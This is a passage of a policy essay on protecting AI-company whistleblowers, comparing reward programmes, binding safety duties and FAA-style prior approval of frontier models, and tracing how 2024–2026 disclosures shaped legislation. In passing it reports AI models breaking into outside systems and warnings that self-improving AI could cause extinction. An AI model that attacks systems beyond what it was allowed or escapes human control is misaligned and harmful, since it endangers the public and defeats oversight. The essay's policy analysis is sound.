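Beri and Baker argue that the number of false reports matters less than how often they succeed, because a company that expects a fine whether or not it obeys the law has less reason to obey it. False reports that investigators reject mainly waste the investigators' time. The SEC limits the risk by paying whistleblowers only after a successful case, so someone who invents an allegation earns nothing if investigators reject it.

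Reviewing tips can still take a lot of staff time. Critics cited by Beri and Baker say the SEC has only 30 to 50 people to sift tens of thousands of tips. An AI office would probably receive fewer, but each could take longer to assess, because checking a claim about a model is harder than checking an allegation of accounting fraud against bank records.

### Why the results may not carry over to AI

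A reward programme needs fines to draw on. In fiscal 2025 the SEC obtained orders for about $2.7 billion, excluding an old $8 billion Ponzi case and sums settled elsewhere, according to Orrick's *SEC releases fiscal year 2025 enforcement results* (2026). The maximum fine under SB 53, $1 million, would narrowly miss the SEC's threshold for an award. If California paid 30 percent anyway, the whistleblower would receive $300,000, little more than half a year's pay for a typical Anthropic engineer. At the same rate, a €15 million fine under the EU's AI Act would support an award of up to €4.5 million.

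AI staff also have more to lose than most whistleblowers. Dey, Heese and Perez Cavazos, in *How Costly is Whistleblowing?*, estimated that someone who uses the False Claims Act can expect to receive about $140,000. That helps to replace lost income in an ordinary career, but it is about three months' pay for the same Anthropic engineer. The lowest estimate of the equity that Daniel Kokotajlo risked is $1.7 million. A regulator paying a 30 percent award would have to collect about $5.7 million to match that amount. If the whistleblower saw only a one in ten chance of success, the regulator would have to collect about $57 million for the expected award to match it.

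Equity also creates a conflict of interest, because a report that leads to a large fine or delays a product can reduce the value of the whistleblower's shares. Beri and Baker suggest paying AI whistleblowers a higher percentage of fines than the SEC does, unless the fines are very large. Some staff are so wealthy that no plausible award would change their minds, and a regulator that acts on reports may matter more to them.

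Whether anyone reports a problem also depends on how many people know about it. OpenAI credited 287 people with work on GPT-4, and Google DeepMind credited 1,254 with work on its first Gemini models, according to a count in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). A violation of such an agreement would be hard to hide from so many people if it involved the whole project, but a company could restrict it to a small, trusted group. As AI takes over more of the engineering, fewer people will need to know.

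Anonymity is also harder to keep in a small group. The SEC removes the case name and the award percentage from its published award decisions, which protects whistleblowers' identities because it brings hundreds of cases a year against many companies. If an AI regulator announced an award after fining one of a handful of frontier developers, colleagues could probably guess the recipient. Baker and colleagues suggest that companies regularly send all relevant staff to a building that the inspectors control, so that a whistleblower's visit would look like everyone else's.

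The largest difference is timing. The wrongdoing in Beri and Baker's cases was usually ongoing, and where they could date its end, it had typically lasted about three years. A fraud investigation can still recover money for investors after that long, but no payment could undo a catastrophe. An AI programme would therefore have to work mostly by deterring managers from taking risks because they expect someone to report them. But managers have little to fear from a report if their decision breaks no rule, because without a violation there is no fine and no award for the whistleblower.

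Whistleblower rewards can work for physical dangers when the law requires companies to deal with them, as it does in car safety. In 2021 the US road safety regulator paid its first whistleblower award, $24.3 million, to a former Hyundai safety engineer (Nicodemus, 2021). Carmakers must report and repair safety defects, so hiding one is a violation even if nobody has been hurt.

Beri and Baker think whistleblower rewards could help enforce one set of existing AI rules, the US export controls on advanced chips. Smuggling is plainly illegal, and the people who notice it may work for a shipping firm or a data centre, with no equity in an AI developer to lose.

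## Whether protecting whistleblowers reduces the need for regulation

Congress has not passed protections for AI whistleblowers or safety rules for AI companies. A whistleblower law is probably easier to pass, because many people who disagree about safety rules support protecting whistleblowers. Whether such a law would reduce the need for safety rules depends largely on what happens after an employee reports something.

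### The argument for protection as a first step

Bullock and Arnold made much of the argument in 2025. It has five premises:

1. People inside frontier developers know about dangers that governments do not.
2. Fear of retaliation keeps some of them silent.
3. More of them would speak if the law protected them.
4. Someone would act on what they reported.
5. The protection would cost companies and the public little.

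If all five are true, legislators can reduce the danger now and continue to argue about everything else.

There is good evidence that insiders know more than outsiders. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of how companies use their own models, found that developers sometimes use a system internally for a long time before releasing it. They may also have reasons never to release their most advanced systems. At the time, nobody governed this internal use. SB 53 now requires large developers to send California summaries of its risks, and METR works inside Anthropic, so outsiders know somewhat more than they did, but companies can still keep a great deal secret. Katyal argued in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) that trade secrecy and copyright can stop outsiders from examining an algorithm, and that whistleblowing may be a way around this. Katyal was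 writing about discrimination, but the same obstacle applies to safety tests.

Staff also have reasons to be afraid of speaking up, though nobody has counted how many keep quiet out of fear. Sayidali and colleagues point out that Ryan Beiermeister's dismissal from OpenAI warns everyone still there, because almost nobody could prove that it was retaliation. Colleagues may take it as a warning even if the company had a good reason to dismiss her. A ban on retaliation would also do nothing for staff who keep quiet because they don't expect anyone to act on their concerns.

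The evidence that legal protection leads people to speak up is weaker than supporters of protection suggest. Ganz and Koch write that whistleblower protections surface 40 percent of fraud in other industries, compared with 16.5 percent for internal audits. Cortese, Hong and Lin (2025), in *Stopping AI Harm Starts with Protecting Whistleblowers*, cite a 2007 report in which whistleblowers detected 43 percent of fraud cases in private companies and professional auditors detected 19 percent. Both comparisons show that whistleblowers find a lot of fraud, but not how many of them would have kept quiet without legal protection. The percentages also cover only detected fraud.

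A new law might also encourage people who don't know they already have rights. LawAI suggests that an employee who reads about a statute written for AI staff may be more willing to come forward, even if an older law would have covered the same report. This is plausible, but California's first official figures, due in January 2027, will not be enough to test it because they will show how many covered employees made reports without showing how many would have done so before SB 53.

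The weakest premise is that someone would act on a whistleblower's warning. After Jacob Coxon resigned, the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen complained in *Concerns over AI Corporations’ Safety Failures Reach Fever Pitch* that the United States had no agency capable of investigating serious AI incidents. That is close to true of the federal government but less true of California, whose attorney general later sued OpenAI over its testing of advanced models. Protecting employees also can't make a company heed their warnings. If OpenAI's executives dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of model testing, as The New York Times reported, a law protecting those employees' jobs would not have delayed the tests.

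The burden on companies does look light, since the federal bill would require only that they not retaliate. Katyal counted whistleblower protections in more than fifty federal statutes besides the one for government employees, so large employers are used to them. The more serious risk is that legislators who have protected whistleblowers will feel that they have dealt with AI.

### Protection before or instead of rules

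Some supporters of whistleblower protection are wary of other AI laws. Bullock and Arnold name Martin Casado of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the policy writer Dean Ball, who both reacted favourably to SB 53 when it was still mostly about whistleblowers. Senator Wiener added the transparency duties in July 2025, after Bullock and Arnold had published their article, so the article is not evidence that either man supported the final law.

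Representative Jay Obernolte sponsored the House version of the AI Whistleblower Protection Act while leading an effort to stop states from regulating AI. If both measures had passed in 2025, staff would have gained protection just as states lost the power to write the rules whose violations staff might report. Obernolte has since proposed federal duties for frontier developers, so he evidently does not think whistleblower protection is enough on its own.

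Other supporters want more regulation but do not expect it soon. Shortly after the Trump administration promised to remove "onerous" AI regulation, Cortese and colleagues argued that insiders might be the only people left to expose risks to the public. Sayidali and colleagues want Congress to act before a disaster. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act after the Enron accounting scandal and the Dodd-Frank Act after the 2008 financial crisis, too late for employees to prevent either one.

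These are good reasons to protect whistleblowers before everyone agrees on safety rules. An official who hears about a dangerous test result can at least ask questions, warn the people at risk or tell legislators that the law has a gap. But protection does not replace those rules, because without them the official may have no power to make the company change anything.

### Protection with duties and an agency

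Poppy Alexander, a lawyer for the Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen, argued against relying on protection alone in Bloomberg Tax's *AI Whistleblowers Can’t Carry the Burden of Regulating Industry* (2025). She traced the idea to the Covid-19 pandemic, when Colorado legislators thought that rules could not keep up with the virus. They therefore protected workers who raised safety concerns during a public health emergency, since workers could see the dangers. Several states then considered the same approach for AI. Alexander supports whistleblower protection itself, and testified in favour of Colorado's AI bill, which failed.

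She objected to what she called a "protection-as-regulation model". Investors had put more than $100 billion into building AI products quickly, and she thought it unfair and possibly dangerous to expect individual employees to stand in the way. She also feared that relying on them would reduce the pressure to regulate the technology.

The second fear has not come true so far. SB 53 gained safety duties as its whistleblower protections became narrower, and the FRONTIER Act contains duties but no whistleblower section. Alexander's point about fairness is more convincing. If the law requires a safety test, the company is responsible for running it, whether or not an employee is brave enough to report the company for skipping it.

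Ganz and Koch similarly call whistleblower protections extremely important for AI but say it is "equally important" to have an agency with the power to act on reports. Beri and Baker describe whistleblower programmes as a tool for uncovering breaches of AI regulations, which assumes such regulations exist. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* likewise treats whistleblower protection, outside evaluation and public disclosure as complementary ways to make the industry more transparent.

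Protecting whistleblowers can work without rules written for AI, but officials need some legal authority to act on what they learn. Attorneys general could respond to Meta's leaked chatbot rules because they already enforced consumer protection law. Protected whistleblowers may reduce how much a regulator has to inspect, since staff notice things that inspectors miss. But someone still has to decide what companies must do and have the power to enforce it.

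### Licensing and prior approval

Others think staff warnings justify direct control over which models companies may build or release. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2026), Senator Bernie Sanders, who wants to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, cited what "the very people building this technology" admit. Public Citizen used the same warnings to demand federal safeguards instead of voluntary pauses. Coxon called the race a "hubristic gamble that should not be launched from a private company's Slack", as Euronews (2026) reported. More whistleblowing would not answer this objection, which is about who makes the decision.

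*Certified Safe* (2024) sets out a detailed plan for prior approval, based mainly on how the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft designs. It would apply to models that need more than a set amount of computing power to train:

1. Before training, the company describes the model, estimates how its abilities will develop and shows that it has agreed safety and security measures in place. It cannot start until the regulator authorises the training.
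2. During training, which the regulator monitors, the two sides draw up a list of requirements and plan experiments to show that the model meets each one.
3. After training, the company runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results.
4. If the model passes, the regulator sets the conditions under which the company may deploy it and the safety measures that must continue afterwards.

Prior approval would put the burden of proof on the company, which would have to persuade the regulator that its model is safe even if no employee complained. At present, an employee who sees a danger has to persuade an official that it is serious.

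The plan in *Certified Safe* would still need whistleblowers. One of the main challenges the paper identifies is that a company could secretly use an unapproved model internally. A regulator might learn of this only from someone who works there, and the plan calls for stronger federal whistleblower protections before approval begins.

Opponents think licensing would slow the industry down. According to Fortune (2026), David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, accused Anthropic's Dario Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that license American drivers. The magazine replied that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. Aviation is one of them, but its regulators have reliable tests. *Certified Safe* acknowledges that someone would still have to create reliable experiments for AI models and specify what a model must show to count as safe. A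 licence based on poor tests could delay useful products and give the public false confidence in dangerous ones.

Warnings about a race support binding rules more directly than they support whistleblower protection. Protecting researchers from dismissal would not change what a competitor does, whereas a rule that applied to every company could.

Voluntary cooperation also has legal risks. After Amodei and Altman called for a slowdown, four subscribers to AI services filed a proposed class action alleging that the companies had broken antitrust law by coordinating one, according to Lau and colleagues. If a law required the slowdown, companies would not have to agree on it among themselves. Florida has asked for OpenAI to be barred from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. If Florida succeeds, OpenAI could face something like prior approval before Congress passes any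 law.

### Expert warnings and hidden facts

A whistleblower law can keep an employee from losing their job, override a confidentiality agreement and bring evidence to an official who can investigate it. Someone giving an expert warning often needs none of these. Coxon had already resigned, disclosed no secret and had not seen Anthropic compromise safety. An official who received the same message in confidence would not have known which records to request.

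The law may not protect a warning about highly speculative harm, which probably falls short of a "substantial and specific" danger. Legislators could lower the standard, but then agencies would receive many forecasts that they could not confirm or act on. People who make these forecasts mostly need freedom to speak in public and legislators who will listen.

The table compares what could happen to three kinds of message under each approach.

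| Message | Protection alone | Protection with binding duties | Prior approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company skipped a safety test it had promised to run | Protected if the omission creates a serious danger, but officials may have nothing to enforce | Officials can investigate a breach and seek a penalty | The regulator can withhold approval |
| A test found a serious danger that no rule covers | Officials learn of it and can ask the company to act | Much the same, unless the company has a general duty to deal with serious risks | The company may have to fix the problem before release |
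| Superintelligence may kill everyone | Little effect | Little effect | The regulator can consider the argument when it sets conditions |

Some warnings depend on facts that the public doesn't have. If a researcher's estimate of the danger comes from unpublished experiments, a protected report would let an official see the experiments and judge the estimate.

### What sceptics get right

The AI staff who are most worried have the most reason to resign or write an essay, while colleagues who think the risks are manageable stay at work and attract no attention. A legislator should therefore not infer from a series of resignations that most employees agree with those who left. The slowdown letter of July 2026 gives a somewhat broader picture because Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist signed it (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*), but its signatories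 were also self-selected. Self-selection does not weaken a factual report that a company skipped a test, because the test will be missing from the records no matter who noticed.

Forecasts are harder to defend. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, the freelance writer Ioan Marc Jones (2026) complained that Coxon gave few details and no evidence, and that there was no evidence of AI systems improving themselves. He also listed earlier technology predictions that had failed, from the end of spam email to work in the metaverse. Part of his complaint is out of date, because a month later METR found that AI might be close to doubling the pace of Anthropic's research, which supports one step in Coxon's argument. That finding does not show that AI improving itself would end in human extinction, and no current test can confirm Evan Hubinger's estimate that the chance of extinction is above 10 percent.

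A warning also doesn't become more reliable because more people hear it. Lichtenberg cites Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's idea of an "availability cascade", in which a claim seems more plausible simply because people keep repeating it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so we can't tell from the 100 million views of Coxon's posts whether the warning was true.

Jones also accused the industry of "criti-hype", or frightening the public to make its products look powerful, which may well benefit executives. The accusation fits Coxon less well, who gave up unvested Anthropic equity but still held equity in OpenAI. Other critics have moved to competitors or nonprofits that benefit from public concern about AI, so their predictions deserve some caution. But an engineer who resents a manager may still be right about a broken safeguard. Ganz and Koch would protect reports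 whatever the motive, because employers often use evidence of mixed motives to defeat valid claims.

Two proposals would reduce the risk that disclosures expose trade secrets or help attackers. LawAI suggests a government office that receives reports securely, perhaps as the only channel the law protects. Baker and colleagues suggest that employees could be allowed to give inspectors only the very small amount of information needed to identify a violation. But someone could still hack the office or bribe its staff, and a limited disclosure may leave out details that an expert needs to assess the problem.

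Another objection is that AI staff criticise their companies so often that they can hardly need protection. There is some support for this at Anthropic, where Hubinger and the safety researchers Samuel Marks and Joe Benton all publicly backed Coxon while working there, and Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Anthropic staff apparently have considerable freedom to say that the technology is dangerous.

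But these public statements contained opinions and little confidential information, so they do not show that the same people could safely give a regulator a damaging test result. The number of people who speak out is also no guide to how many stay silent. The silence of former OpenAI staff before 2024, for instance, did not mean they had no complaints.

### Whether disclosures changed any law

The best documented influence is on whistleblower legislation. Senator Grassley wrote to Altman about OpenAI's restrictive agreements in August 2024, nine months before he introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. Bullock and Arnold say the controversy over the agreements helped convince lawmakers, industry employees and commentators that the existing law had gaps. They support the bill, but Grassley's letter shows that its sponsor was concerned about the same problem.

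According to Cortese and colleagues, New Jersey's Assembly passed a resolution in January 2025 urging AI companies to set up anonymous reporting channels and give up retaliation and non-disparagement agreements. The Right to Warn letter had made much the same requests seven months earlier. The state's resolutions, which are not binding, also describe employees as "among the few" people capable of holding the companies accountable without government oversight, closely following the letter's wording.

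The Right to Warn letter's link to SB 53 is less direct. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* cites the letter in its section on protecting whistleblowers, and Senator Wiener drew on the report when he expanded the bill. But the bill already protected whistleblowers in March 2025, when only a draft of the report was out, so the report can't have been the origin of those protections. The report had more influence on the bill's transparency duties, which the letter had not asked governments to impose. SB 53 is the one binding law in this group, and the letter was probably one of several influences on it.

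Coxon's resignation came closest to producing a federal safety law. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* cites a Semafor report that Senators Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune were negotiating a bipartisan AI safety bill. Unnamed sources familiar with the talks told Semafor that the resignation had largely motivated the bill. Their claim is more believable because Cruz publicly called the risk "scary as hell" within about 48 hours of Coxon's posts.

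But the senators had other reasons to act. AI models had broken into outside systems, and the day after Coxon resigned, OpenAI was urging congressional offices to pass safety legislation. By 29 September the talks had stalled. Cruz said that the two parties did not yet agree on the bill and that any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

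Other proposals predated the resignation and only gained attention after it. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported on 15 September that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their AI bill. They had published a framework for AI legislation in 2023. Representative Ted Lieu renewed his call for a legal requirement that developers be able to shut their models down.

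The timing of Coxon's resignation matters because similar earlier warnings had much less effect. Jan Leike's resignation post in 2024 had 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's in February 2026 had about one million. Lichtenberg notes that public opinion turned against data centres in February and March 2026. By September, 64 percent of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos poll said building them rapidly was not a good thing. *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (Lambert, 2026) suggests that the public was not ready to react to the earlier warnings, and that events such as the attack on Hugging Face had since changed that.

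The dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements reached far fewer people than Coxon's posts but has a clearer connection to legislation. Kokotajlo and the reporters who obtained the contracts revealed a specific practice that legislators could forbid. Coxon's warning gave them nothing as specific to forbid, and they still had to agree on what a safety law should require.
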